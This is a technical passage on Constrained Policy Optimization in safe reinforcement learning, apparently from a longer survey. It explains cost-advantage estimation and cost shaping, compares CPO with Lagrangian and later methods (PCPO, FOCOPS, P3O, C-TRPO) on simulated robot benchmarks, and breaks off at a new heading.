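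The same code computes $c$ and $b$ in different units. It takes $c$ from the total cost of a run and $b$ from the average cost advantage per step, omitting the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the surrogate contains. At $\gamma=0.99$ this makes $b$ 100 times too small and $s$ 10,000 times too small. The limit then seems to lie far outside the trust region even when it is close, so the program tends to alternate between ignoring the limit and pure recovery. The line search has the same mismatch and accepts cost increases 100 times too large. A poor benchmark result for CPO may therefore be due to the code.

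### Estimating the cost advantages

The gradient $b$ is only as good as the cost advantages behind it. Achiam and colleagues estimate them with a second network, which learns the expected future cost $V_C(s)$ of each state. At every step, the program computes how much worse things went than this network predicted:

$$e_t=c_t+\gamma V_C(s_{t+1})-V_C(s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$. Generalised advantage estimation then adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

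$$\hat A_C(s_t,a_t)=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\kappa)^l\,e_{t+l}.$$

The setting $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\kappa=1$, the sum equals the discounted cost that followed the action, minus the prediction $V_C(s_t)$. That cost reflects every consequence of the action, but also all later chance events and actions. A smaller $\kappa$ reduces this noise by relying more on the network's predictions, which may be wrong.

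For the reward, Achiam and colleagues used $\kappa=0.95$ throughout. For the cost, they used $\kappa=1$ on the simplest robot, a point that moves in a plane, where the choice made no difference. On the four-legged robot and the humanoid, $\kappa=1$ exaggerated the cost gradients and led to unsafe steps, so they used 0.5 and report that 0.92 worked nearly as well. With their discount factor of 0.995, an error ten steps after an action has a weight of 0.95 at $\kappa=1$, about 0.41 at $\kappa=0.92$, and less than 0.001 at $\kappa=0.5$.

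Noise tends to make a gradient too long, since random errors in thousands of components all add to its squared length. Lengthening $b$ without changing its direction exaggerates a step's effect on cost, which makes steps more cautious when the policy is within the limit but less safe when it is over the limit. In the two-weight example with $c=0.1$, suppose the estimate of $b$ is $(5,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$. CPO then calculates that a tiny change of the first weight will remove the whole excess, and takes the step $(-0.02, 0.199)$. The true cost falls by only 0.02, so the policy stays 0.08 over the limit. The line search does not correct this, because it uses the same exaggerated advantages.

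A small $\kappa$ can make a dangerous action look harmless. If an action leads to a collision 50 steps later, the estimate can reflect this only if the cost network has already learned to predict the collision from the states that follow the action.

### Adding a safety margin to the cost

With so many sources of error, Achiam and colleagues recommend building in a margin. The simplest way would be to lower $d$. They instead raise the cost function, a technique called cost shaping:

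$$C^+(s,a,s')=C(s,a,s')+\Delta(s,a,s'),\qquad \Delta\ge0.$$

CPO then limits the expected total of $C^+$ to $d$. Since $C^+$ is never below $C$, any policy that meets this limit also keeps the expected total of $C$ within $d$.

In the experiments, $\Delta$ was the estimated probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within the next $T$ steps. A network with one hidden layer of 32 units learned to predict this from the agent's runs, with 25 training steps per update in most tasks. The horizon $T$ was 5 steps for the point robot and 20 for the others. One task, whose runs lasted only 15 steps, did not use shaping.

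The predictor turns a sudden cost into a gradual one. Without shaping, a robot heading for an unsafe region incurs no cost until it crosses the boundary. With shaping, it incurs a cost of 0.1 in a state with a 10% chance of failure and 0.8 where the chance is 80%. Unsafe states may be rare in a batch of runs, but states that could lead to them are more common, so the cost gradient is estimated from more data.

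The size of the margin is harder to control this way than by lowering $d$. Suppose a robot heads straight for an unsafe region, spends one step there and never returns. With a perfect predictor and $T=20$, this visit adds 21 to the total cost before discounting, 1 for the unsafe step and 1 for each of the 20 steps before it. Under a limit of 10, such visits can happen in fewer than half of all runs, although the original constraint would allow ten per run. In Ant-Gather, where a four-legged robot collects apples and must avoid bombs, the limit was only 0.2, and Achiam and colleagues multiplied $\Delta$ by 0.01. Even with this scaling, twenty steps with a predicted probability of 1 add 0.2, the entire limit.

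Shaping made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error in the paper's tests, but it is not guaranteed to do so in general. It adds a margin only where the predictor forecasts a failure. A danger the agent has never encountered adds nothing to the cost, and as the policy becomes safer, new runs contain fewer failures to train the predictor on.

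## Do trained agents stay within the limit in experiments?

### Circle and Gather

Achiam and colleagues first tested CPO on two tasks in which an agent earns the most reward by exceeding the cost limit. In Circle, the task from the fixed-penalty test, each step outside a narrow strip through the centre of the circle incurs a cost of 1. For the four-legged ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends 3 to either side of the centre, so about four-fifths of the circle lies outside it. No wall keeps the robot inside the strip, and its best path within the limit follows two straight lines. In Gather, the agent earns a reward of 10 for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

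The experiments used three simulated bodies: a point robot, an ant, and a humanoid with a state of 102 numbers. The humanoid attempted only the Circle task. The results for each task are averages over several training runs, each started from a different random seed.

| Task | Steps per run | Cost limit | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
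| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 10 |

The limit of 0.1 in Point-Gather is strict. It allows the agent to collect about one bomb every ten runs, on a map with eight bombs and only two apples.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a Lagrangian method, which they call primal-dual optimisation, that used the same trust region and line search. They also ran TRPO to confirm that the best unconstrained behaviour breaks the limit. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five tasks and kept it there. With the point robot, it tracked the limit almost exactly. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit by the end of training, but often over- or under-corrected on the way. CPO controlled cost better without sacrificing reward.

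In every task except Point-Gather, however, the published curves show the shaped cost instead of the true cost. The shaped cost is never lower than the true cost, so the curves do not hide violations. But they mainly show that CPO can hold a cost at a target when that cost includes a smooth, learned warning signal. They are weaker evidence that it can do the same with the sudden costs a designer would write down.

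In a separate comparison, Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with and without shaping and plotted the true cost for both. Shaping generally improved compliance, but agents trained without it still came close to the limit, which suggests that CPO's approximations were fairly accurate on these tasks. They present the results as learning curves and give no figures for how far or how often the cost exceeded the limit.

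### Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested CPO on much harder problems. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has 18 tasks with cost limits. Each task combines one of three robots (a point, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo" with twelve controls) with one of three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons or pushing a box) at one of two difficulty levels. Depending on the task, the robot must avoid marked danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes randomly before every run, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

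In Ray and colleagues' experiments, each step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1. A run lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on total undiscounted cost was 25, so a robot could spend up to 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact. They measured the final policy's reward and cost, and the cost rate over all of training. They ranked every agent over the limit below every agent within it, whatever the rewards.

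The experiments compared CPO with TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that keeps policy changes small by simpler means than TRPO. TRPO and PPO each ran both without a cost limit and with one enforced by a learned multiplier. The scores in Achiam's 2021 thesis are averages over all 18 tasks, with three seeds per task, relative to unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is the cost above the limit of 25, divided by unconstrained PPO's cost above that limit.

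| Method | Reward | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO exceeded the limit in nearly every task. The Lagrangian methods removed almost all of the violation but lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the reward. Achiam acknowledges that these results contradict the 2017 finding. The thesis describes Safety Gym as revealing CPO's limitations and prompting a move towards Lagrangian methods with PID control.

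Results varied widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With the point robot, CPO earned as much reward as PPO with 35% of PPO's violation. With Doggo, CPO earned 55% of PPO's reward, and its violation was 1.07 times PPO's, compared with 1.51 times for TRPO, the method CPO is based on. The Lagrangian methods met the limit with Doggo almost perfectly, mostly because they failed at the task. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 5% of PPO's reward and PPO-Lagrangian earned none. The ranking rule places these agents above CPO, but it would rank a robot that never moved just as highly.

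### Why the excess persisted

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to errors in the surrogate it uses to predict cost, because CPO appeared to keep the predicted cost within the limit. They also conclude that these tasks are harder than the ones on which CPO had succeeded.

The benchmark experiments ran CPO without the learned failure predictor that had given it a safety margin in 2017. Leaving it out probably worsened CPO's violations of the limit, but it is unlikely to be the main cause, because CPO came close to the limit without the predictor in the earlier tasks. CPO's theory also assumes discounted costs, while the benchmark's limit applies to undiscounted costs, and this mismatch may have contributed.

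Neither explains why the cost stayed above the limit. CPO measures the cost again before every update, so one would expect each update to correct the previous one's error. Sampling noise alone should leave the cost fluctuating around the limit. For the cost to stay above it, the updates have to err repeatedly in the same direction.

For example, suppose that each update removes only a fifth of the excess cost it was meant to remove, because the estimated cost gradient is too large. Suppose the reward-seeking part of the step also adds 1 unit of cost that the surrogate did not include, perhaps because the robot moves into more crowded areas. The cost then settles 5 units above the limit, where each update removes 1 unit and adds 1 unit. At every update, CPO's predicted cost for the next policy is exactly at the limit.

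A Lagrangian method can't settle above the limit, because its multiplier keeps growing until the measured cost comes down, even if every prediction is wrong. The multiplier depends on a running total of past violations, which makes it overshoot but also corrects errors that are always in the same direction. CPO keeps no such total, so it doesn't use the evidence that earlier updates fell short. This explanation fits the Safety Gym results, but Ray and colleagues did not report testing it.

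The 2017 comparison tried only two learning rates for the Lagrangian method's multiplier, which may also have affected the results. In 2019, Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand, but they warn that each might still be able to perform better.

### Does the result hold on other robots?

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) compared seven safe methods and plain TRPO on a wider range of robots, including robot arms and a drone. They built every method on the same TRPO code, with networks of the same size, so that differences in the results would come from how each method handles cost. The target cost was zero.

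Their findings broadly agree with those from Safety Gym. CPO and a close relative, projection-based CPO, kept the reward near that of unconstrained TRPO. They learned safe behaviour on simple robots but struggled on robots with many joints. Lagrangian methods reduced cost the most but sacrificed reward, especially on complex robots, and had trouble earning any reward with the arms. CPO also had difficulty in a task where the robot follows several moving targets. CPO, projection-based CPO and the Lagrangian methods all had trouble reaching zero violations.

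Zhao and colleagues also replaced fixed danger zones with "ghosts" that move towards the robot. Most of the safe methods then had lower costs relative to TRPO than before, but TRPO's own cost rises sharply when hazards chase the robot. A method's relative cost can therefore fall even if the robot touches as many hazards as before.

### Same algorithm, different code

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym and introduced SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. Its single-robot results cover 20 navigation tasks, in which the robot must avoid hazards or boundaries, and six tasks in which a walking, running or swimming robot must stay under a speed limit. The table summarises the scores for three methods. Cost is relative to the limit, so a cost above 1 is a violation, and reward is relative to unconstrained PPO.

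| Method | Navigation tasks within limit | Average cost, navigation | Average reward, navigation | Speed tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 1.23 | 0.64 | 4 of 6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 5 of 6 |

In these results, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian no longer differ much in how they trade reward against cost. Both use TRPO's trust region. PPO-Lagrangian is safer and gets about half the reward. Its average cost is below the limit, but its cost exceeds the limit in six navigation tasks.

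Ji and colleagues state that all the safe methods met the limit on the speed tasks, but some of the costs they report exceed it. The worst was TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid, at 2.38 times the limit. CPO stayed within the limit on all six tasks. The cost of a new policy should be easier to predict on these tasks than in navigation, because they involve much less chance and the robot's speed depends directly on its own actions.

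Ji and colleagues also examined how costs varied during training. Both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian oscillated around the limit, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more time far above and far below it. This supports the original argument for computing the multiplier afresh at each update, at least for keeping costs steady.

Another comparison gives reason to doubt any ranking based on a single implementation. Ji and colleagues ran CPO in three implementations: their own, OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, and an independent library called RL-Safety-Algorithms. Each cell gives relative reward, then relative cost.

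| Task | SafePO | Safety Starter Agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.08, 1.75 | 0.34, 3.65 | −0.06, 3.30 |
| Car, goals | 0.78, 1.63 | 0.94, 2.49 | 0.46, 1.25 |
| Point, buttons | 0.12, 1.61 | 0.70, 3.01 | 0.03, 3.25 |
| Point, goals | 0.78, 1.10 | 0.81, 1.99 | 0.28, 2.05 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.71, 0.01 | 0.05, 0.19 | 0.36, 0.83 |
| Walker, speed limit | 0.39, 0.81 | 0.44, 1.85 | 0.05, 0.67 |

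On the humanoid, CPO's reward differs by a factor of 14 between SafePO and OpenAI's code. On the walker, agents trained with OpenAI's version exceed the limit, while those trained with the other versions stay within it. These differences are as large as those between rival algorithms, and they are plausible because it is easy to get a sign wrong or mismatch units when coding CPO's update.

Some of the pattern holds whichever code is used. All three versions of CPO exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks in the comparison. TRPO-Lagrangian was closer to the limit on average in every library, though the size of the gap depended on the code. CPO averaged 1.52 times the limit in SafePO, 2.79 in OpenAI's code and 2.46 in RL-Safety-Algorithms, compared with 1.09, 0.92 and 0.78 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

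Achiam's thesis speculates that most of the differences between published methods for giving agents exploration bonuses come from tuning, and that equally well-tuned versions of the same idea would perform about equally. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian are different ideas, but their near-identical averages in SafePO suggest that tuning matters a great deal in safe reinforcement learning too.

### A limit of zero

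All of these benchmarks except GUARD allow some unsafe behaviour. *SB-TRPO*, published in December 2025, argues that none should be allowed when any unsafe act would be a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person. It sets the limit to zero and proposes a new policy update for that case.

A zero limit is awkward for CPO, which may have to spend most of training on recovery steps that ignore reward.

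The paper proves that this can trap the agent, using an example that can be pictured as a room. The agent earns reward for entering the room, and once inside it can take a harmless action or a harmful one. The best policy is to always enter and take the harmless action. But if the agent starts by choosing at random, entering sometimes leads to harm. A recovery step therefore never makes entering more likely, and the agent ends up causing no harm but earning less reward than it safely could.

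SB-TRPO asks for less at each update. Let $c_k^*$ be the lowest cost that any policy in the trust region can reach. The new policy has to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the possible reduction:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le J_C(\pi_k)-\beta\,\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-c_k^*\bigr).$$

It maximises reward subject to this constraint. With $\beta=1$ the rule is essentially CPO with a zero limit, but the experiments use $\beta=0.75$. For problems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that the exact update converges to the lowest possible cost and, when $\beta$ is below 1, also to the highest reward available at that cost.

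In the two-weight example used earlier to compute CPO's step, a policy with an excess of 0.3 took the recovery step $(-0.2, 0)$, which lowered both cost and reward by 0.2. With $\beta=0.75$, SB-TRPO requires the cost to fall by only 0.15. The best step that achieves this, $(-0.15, 0.132)$, lowers the reward by just 0.018. Solving for this step is numerically fragile for large networks, so in practice SB-TRPO mixes the pure reward step with the pure cost step, using just enough of the cost step to reach the required reduction. Here the mixture is $(-0.15, 0.021)$, which lowers the reward by 0.129. That is less than the 0.2 lost with CPO's recovery step, but much more than the 0.018 lost with the best step.

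The paper compares the method with ten earlier methods from SafePO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds. It reports the safety probability, which is the share of runs with no cost, and the safe reward, which is the average reward when every unsafe run counts as zero. Each cell gives safe reward, then safety probability.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
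| Car, circle | 7.5, 99% | 0.96, 99% | 11, 81% | 7.5, 86% |
| Point, push | 0.33, 79% | −1.2, 77% | −0.49, 78% | −0.29, 59% |
| Car, push | 0.38, 71% | −1.3, 93% | −0.19, 89% | −0.13, 65% |
| Point, goals | 1.6, 68% | −1.3, 86% | 0.09, 79% | 1.3, 47% |
| Car, goals | 1.4, 66% | −0.73, 82% | 0.23, 75% | 1.2, 45% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860, 100% | 880, 100% | 72, 60% | 510, 58% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 48, 98% | −3.8, 99% | 1.3, 33% | 18, 57% |

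CPO was often the safest of these four methods, but its reward was negative in five of the seven tasks, the opposite of its weakness in Safety Gym. Its update directions help explain this. On the car's circle task, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of its time in recovery. Most of SB-TRPO's updates were at 60 to 70 degrees to the gradient, so they still made some progress on reward.

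SB-TRPO was the only one of the four to earn a positive reward in every task, but it is far from meeting a zero limit. On the two goal tasks, about a third of its runs contained at least one violation. If a violation is a catastrophe, neither SB-TRPO's 68% of runs without a violation nor CPO's 86% is acceptable, and the paper recommends adding safeguards at deployment. The paper does not address safety during training because it assumes that training takes place in simulation.

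The comparison probably makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. The baselines ran with SafePO's default settings in a benchmark where the usual limit is 25, and tuning them for a zero limit might help. A Lagrangian method is particularly disadvantaged because its multiplier can never fall when no cost is below the limit. However, loosening the baselines' limit to 15 did not solve the problem. They became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward, and on the harder ones they earned slightly more reward but were clearly less safe.

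These results also conflict with GUARD's. Both studies set CPO's cost limit to zero. In GUARD, CPO earned nearly as much reward as TRPO but remained unsafe on complex robots, while here it lost that reward and was comparatively safe. The later result fits the theory better, since a policy with a positive cost and a zero limit should often trigger recovery steps. The cause of the conflict is unclear because the robots, hazards and code all differ between the studies.

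### Choosing between CPO and a Lagrangian method

CPO is the better choice when the surrogate predicts cost well. This is most likely when costs are frequent and follow directly from the agent's own movements, as with a speed limit, or when the unsafe region stays in the same place from run to run, as in Circle. In such tasks CPO can hold the cost near the limit during training, and the designer doesn't have to tune a learning rate for the multiplier.

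A Lagrangian method is the safer choice for navigating among scattered hazards, especially with a robot that is hard to control, as long as the final policy matters more than the policies during training. The designer can expect to lose reward, sometimes nearly all of it. If the limit is zero, neither method is satisfactory.

CPO relies heavily on the surrogate, so it makes sense to check the surrogate during training. After each update, a program can compare the predicted cost with the measured cost of the next batch of runs. If the measured cost is repeatedly higher, CPO is making the kind of error it cannot correct by itself, and the designer can lower the limit or switch to a method that adjusts based on measured costs.

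### What the scores leave out

Most of these scores are averages over several training runs, and an average may not match the result of any single run. On the hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian's safety probability averaged 60% across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. A spread that wide is possible only if nearly every seed ended up close to 0% or 100%, so training apparently produced a safe policy about three times and an unsafe one about twice.

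Averaging over runs of one policy can similarly hide high-cost runs. On the point robot's goal task, 86% of CPO's runs under the zero limit had no cost, but the average over all runs was 9.3, so the unsafe runs averaged about 66. Judged by its overall average, this agent would be well within Safety Gym's limit of 25.

Ray and colleagues concede that the cost rate, like any average over training, can be the same whether costs swing wildly or stay steady. They chose it because it corresponds directly to the number of unsafe events. They also point out that an agent that learns only from its own recent experience has to keep having accidents to remember what causes them, which limits what any method of this type can achieve.

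The cost functions are crude as well. In Safety Gym, a step has a cost of 1 whether the agent is in a danger zone, touching a fragile vase, or both. Achiam's thesis describes Safety Gym as useful for judging whether a learning procedure works, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards only roughly resemble those in robotics and don't represent those in other fields.

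Achiam sees this as part of a wider gap between AI safety research and established safety engineering. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers identify hazards early, rate their severity and likelihood, set requirements, and verify them at planned stages of a system's life. They also treat safety as a property of the whole system, since components that each work correctly can still cause an accident together. Achiam argues that most AI safety researchers are unfamiliar with these practices and risk reinventing them. A cost limit resembles a safety requirement, but the experiments take it as given and don't include identifying the hazards it should cover.

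## How have later methods repaired the update?

CPO's update has no solution when the policy is too far over the cost limit. It also requires second-order computation, and it often chooses a step whose predicted cost is exactly at the limit, so a small prediction error can put the new policy over. Later methods address one or more of these defects. They can be compared using the two-weight example from the computation of CPO's step, in which raising either weight raises the reward equally, only the first weight affects cost, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2.

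### When no step meets the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (the method is known as PCPO) splits each update in two. The agent first takes the TRPO step, which ignores cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose surrogate cost is within the limit. With the same linear and quadratic approximations as in CPO, the change in the weights is

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q}}\,H^{-1}g-\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{c+r\sqrt{2\delta/q}}{b^TL^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b.$$

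The matrix $L$ determines what "nearest" means. With $L=H$, it means the smallest KL divergence, and with $L$ equal to the identity matrix, it means the smallest change in the weights. Using the identity matrix avoids computing $H^{-1}b$.

Suppose the old policy is 0.05 below the limit. The first stage gives a step of $(0.141, 0.141)$, and the projection reduces the first component to 0.05, giving $(0.05, 0.141)$. The predicted reward rises by 0.191, compared with 0.244 for CPO. CPO gains more because it moves the second weight further when the constraint limits the first. PCPO leaves the change in the second weight at 0.141, so its step uses only three-quarters of the trust region's radius.

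PCPO's gain is smaller, but it uses a single formula for every level of cost and needs no separate recovery step. If the policy is 0.3 over the limit, CPO's recovery step lowers the reward by 0.2 and leaves an excess of 0.1. PCPO's step, $(-0.3, 0.141)$, removes the whole predicted excess and lowers the reward by only 0.159. However, this step is 0.33 long and ends outside the trust region, where the surrogates are less reliable. For a policy that exceeds the limit by $e$, PCPO's worst-case bounds are therefore CPO's with $\delta$ replaced by $\delta+e^2/(2s)$. This makes the possible error 1.8 times as large in this example, and 5 times as large with an excess of 1.

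The paper's projection condition also omits the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the cost surrogate. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* restores this factor. Code that copies the original condition makes $b$ too small, as in OmniSafe's version of CPO. At $\gamma=0.99$, the correction for a policy already over the limit is then about 100 times too long, and the projection has no trust region to limit its length.

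The PCPO paper reports 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward, averaged over two simulated robot tasks and two traffic management tasks. The gain in reward did not hold in the 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, where PCPO earned 1,729 on the ant against CPO's 3,056, and 4,706 on the humanoid against 6,213, with both methods within the limit. One would expect this lower reward if PCPO often gives up movement that CPO would redirect.

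### Solving for the policy before the network

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS) avoids the matrix $H$ altogether. It first treats the action probabilities in every state as free to take any value, as if there were no network. The best policy within the cost limit and the trust region then has a formula:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

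As in CPO's step, $\nu$ is the multiplier for the cost limit and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the trust region. $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. In the fast-or-slow problem, the formula multiplies the odds of going fast by $e^{(6-\nu)/\lambda}$. With $\nu=7$ and $\lambda=5$, a policy that goes fast 50% of the time is updated to go fast 45% of the time.

The second stage fits the network to $\pi^*$ by using ordinary gradient descent to minimise the average KL divergence between them. It skips states where the network has already moved further than $\delta$ from the old policy, and stops when the average divergence exceeds $\delta$. This avoids the errors introduced by CPO's Taylor approximations and conjugate gradients.

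But finding the exact multipliers requires $Z(s)$, which is a sum or integral over all actions. In practice, FOCOPS therefore keeps $\lambda$ fixed and raises or lowers $\nu$ in proportion to the measured excess cost, as a Lagrangian method does. This gives up CPO's main advantage over Lagrangian methods, which is that it computes the multiplier afresh at every update.

The paper tested FOCOPS on six robots with speed limits, using ten seeds. FOCOPS earned the most reward on five of them, including 1,953 on the hopper against CPO's 1,167 and 2,486 on the walker against CPO's 1,040. Its average cost ended slightly over the limit on two robots, while CPO's was within the limit on all six. On Ant-Circle, FOCOPS earned 966 against CPO's 391 at practically the same cost. It did worse in Belouadah and colleagues' navigation tests, where its cost was about 31 on both goal tasks, over the limit of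 25, and it earned less reward than CPO.

### Penalties and barriers

Other methods replace the constraint with a penalty in the objective. Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds a logarithmic barrier, which falls without bound as the cost approaches the limit. In the fast-or-slow problem the objective becomes $4+6p+t\log(0.3-p)$, which is highest at $p=0.3-t/6$. With $t=0.3$ the agent goes fast 25% of the time and earns 5.5 instead of 5.8. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) describes this kind of bias as a general drawback of explicit penalties. The barrier also requires a feasible starting policy, since the logarithm is undefined over the limit.

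Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) subtracts $\sigma\max(0,\,J_C-d)$ from the objective. This penalises only cost above the limit $d$, which avoids the problem of a fixed weight on all cost. In the fast-or-slow problem, any $\sigma$ above 6 makes 30% the best choice, while below 6 the agent always goes fast. The designer therefore needs a large enough $\sigma$, but Belouadah and colleagues note that a large one can amplify errors in the estimated gradients. Two variants try to soften this trade-off. EPO uses a separate network to set the penalty, while APPO adds a quadratic penalty to a learned multiplier to damp its oscillations.

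### A penalty inside the trust region

Sun and colleagues combine P3O's penalty with CPO's trust region in feasible constraint policy optimisation, presented in May 2026. The update is

$$\max_\pi\;L_R(\pi)-\sigma\max\bigl(0,\,L_C(\pi)-d\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

Every policy in the trust region is now a candidate, so the update always has a solution. If CPO's update is feasible and $\sigma$ is at least as large as its multiplier, the two updates have the same solution. In the two-weight example with an excess of 0.3 and $\sigma=5$, the step is $(-0.194, 0.049)$. The cost falls almost as much as in CPO's recovery step, but the reward falls by 0.146 instead of 0.2. SB-TRPO is also designed to lose less reward, and requires only part of the possible cost reduction. If the penalty is too small, the step may not reduce the cost. For example, with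 an excess of 0.1, CPO's multiplier is 1.58, and $\sigma=1$ gives the step $(0, 0.2)$, which does not reduce the cost.

The new policy's cost can exceed the limit by at most the excess that CPO permits plus any predicted excess left after the update. Sun and colleagues also prove that the violation never grows between updates, but only for a version that accounts for the surrogates' possible error. They acknowledge that this version may take very small steps, a problem that CPO uses a trust region to avoid.

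The penalty's gradient jumps at the cost limit. Sun and colleagues handle this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into three easier steps. The first changes the policy using a smooth quadratic penalty, the second updates a variable for the gap between cost and limit, and the third adds the remaining mismatch to a multiplier. The policy step uses PPO's clipping instead of second-order computation. The loss function printed in the paper mistakenly uses the reward advantage in its cost term, where an implementation needs the cost advantage.

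Sun and colleagues compared their method with CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and the PID method on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. In the final evaluation, its cost was within the limit on six tasks but exceeded it on the two goal tasks, at 29.8 and 31.4. They attribute this to sparse rewards and randomly placed obstacles, which caused difficulties for every method. On the humanoid, its reward was 6,620 at a cost of 5.9, compared with CPO's 6,388 at a cost of 0.2. On the swimmer, its reward was 147, compared with CPO's 39.

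These scores come from a single training seed and ten evaluation seeds. The evaluation also replaced the trained policy with one that always takes the most likely action, which can change the result greatly when a good policy has to be random. In the fast-or-slow problem, a policy that goes fast 30% of the time would always go slow in such a test. In the point robot's circle task, the reward was about 47 in training but 96 in evaluation. P3O's scores on the car's circle task match CPO's to every digit, so at least one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

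A separate test varied $\sigma$ from 5 to 40. Rewards hardly changed, and the costs on the goal tasks stayed between 27 and 34. Once $\sigma$ is large enough, raising it further should not change the exact solution. The remaining violations therefore probably come from errors in the predicted costs or in solving the update, and a stronger penalty would not remove them.

### Keeping the trust region within the limit

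In CPO, the cost limit has no effect on the step until the step would cross it. The policy can therefore head straight for the limit at full speed. Constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), the method of Milosevic and colleagues, instead changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies, so that policies near the limit count as far away. Let $m=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ be the old policy's margin and $y$ the predicted rise in cost. The new divergence is

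$$\bar D_C(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)=\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)+\beta\,\bigl[\phi(m-y)-\phi(m)+\phi'(m)\,y\bigr],$$

and it is infinite if $y$ exceeds $m$. The experiments use $\phi(x)=x\log x$, for which the bracket is about $y^2/(2m)$ when $y$ is small. The same rise in cost therefore uses up more of the trust region as the margin shrinks. The algorithm is otherwise TRPO, with $H+(\beta/m)\,bb^T$ in place of $H$.

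In the two-weight example with a margin of 0.05 and $\beta=1$, this matrix makes a change in the first weight count 21 times as much in the trust region as before. The step is about $(0.009, 0.195)$, which uses a fifth of the margin, while CPO uses all of it. With a margin of 0.3, the limit has no effect on CPO's step of $(0.141, 0.141)$, but C-TRPO's step of $(0.042, 0.180)$ already turns away from the limit.

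The table compares the methods whose steps follow from the same approximations. Each cell gives the step, then the change in reward.

| Method | Policy 0.05 below the limit | Policy 0.3 over the limit | Excess left in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | (0.05, 0.194), +0.244 | (−0.2, 0), −0.2 | 0.1 |
| PCPO | (0.05, 0.141), +0.191 | (−0.3, 0.141), −0.159 | 0, but outside the trust region |
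| Feasible constraint policy optimisation, σ = 5 | (0.05, 0.194), +0.244 | (−0.194, 0.049), −0.146 | 0.106 |
| C-TRPO, β = 1 | (0.009, 0.195), +0.205 | (−0.2, 0), −0.2 | 0.1 |

If the agent could compute the exact divergence, including each candidate's true expected cost, every policy in the trust region would be safe, and training from a feasible policy would never exceed the cost limit. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the policy stays feasible and converges to the best feasible policy. The proof assumes exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, and a parametrisation that can represent every policy. For the practical algorithm, they prove only a bound like CPO's, with $\delta$ reduced by the barrier's share of the divergence.

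The practical algorithm can still leave the feasible set. When this happens, it takes the same recovery steps as CPO and continues them until the cost falls to 80% of the limit, which stops the policy from getting stuck at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 10 million steps per run. They measured cost regret, which adds up every excess over the limit during training. Unlike in the cost rate, safe updates do not offset unsafe ones. C-TRPO's reward was competitive with that of the leading methods. On average, its final cost was within the limit, while CPO's was above it. Its cost regret was notably lower than that of the other methods with high reward. P3O had even lower regret, but also lower reward. Removing either the new divergence or the extended recovery from C-TRPO increased violations.

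C-TRPO did less well in the later tests by Belouadah and colleagues. It met the cost limit of 25 on all five speed tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks, with costs from 28 to 35. On those three, its cost was slightly higher than CPO's and its reward was lower. Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends closely on how accurately the cost advantages are estimated, and they leave the effect of finite samples to future work.

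### Returning to the limit faster

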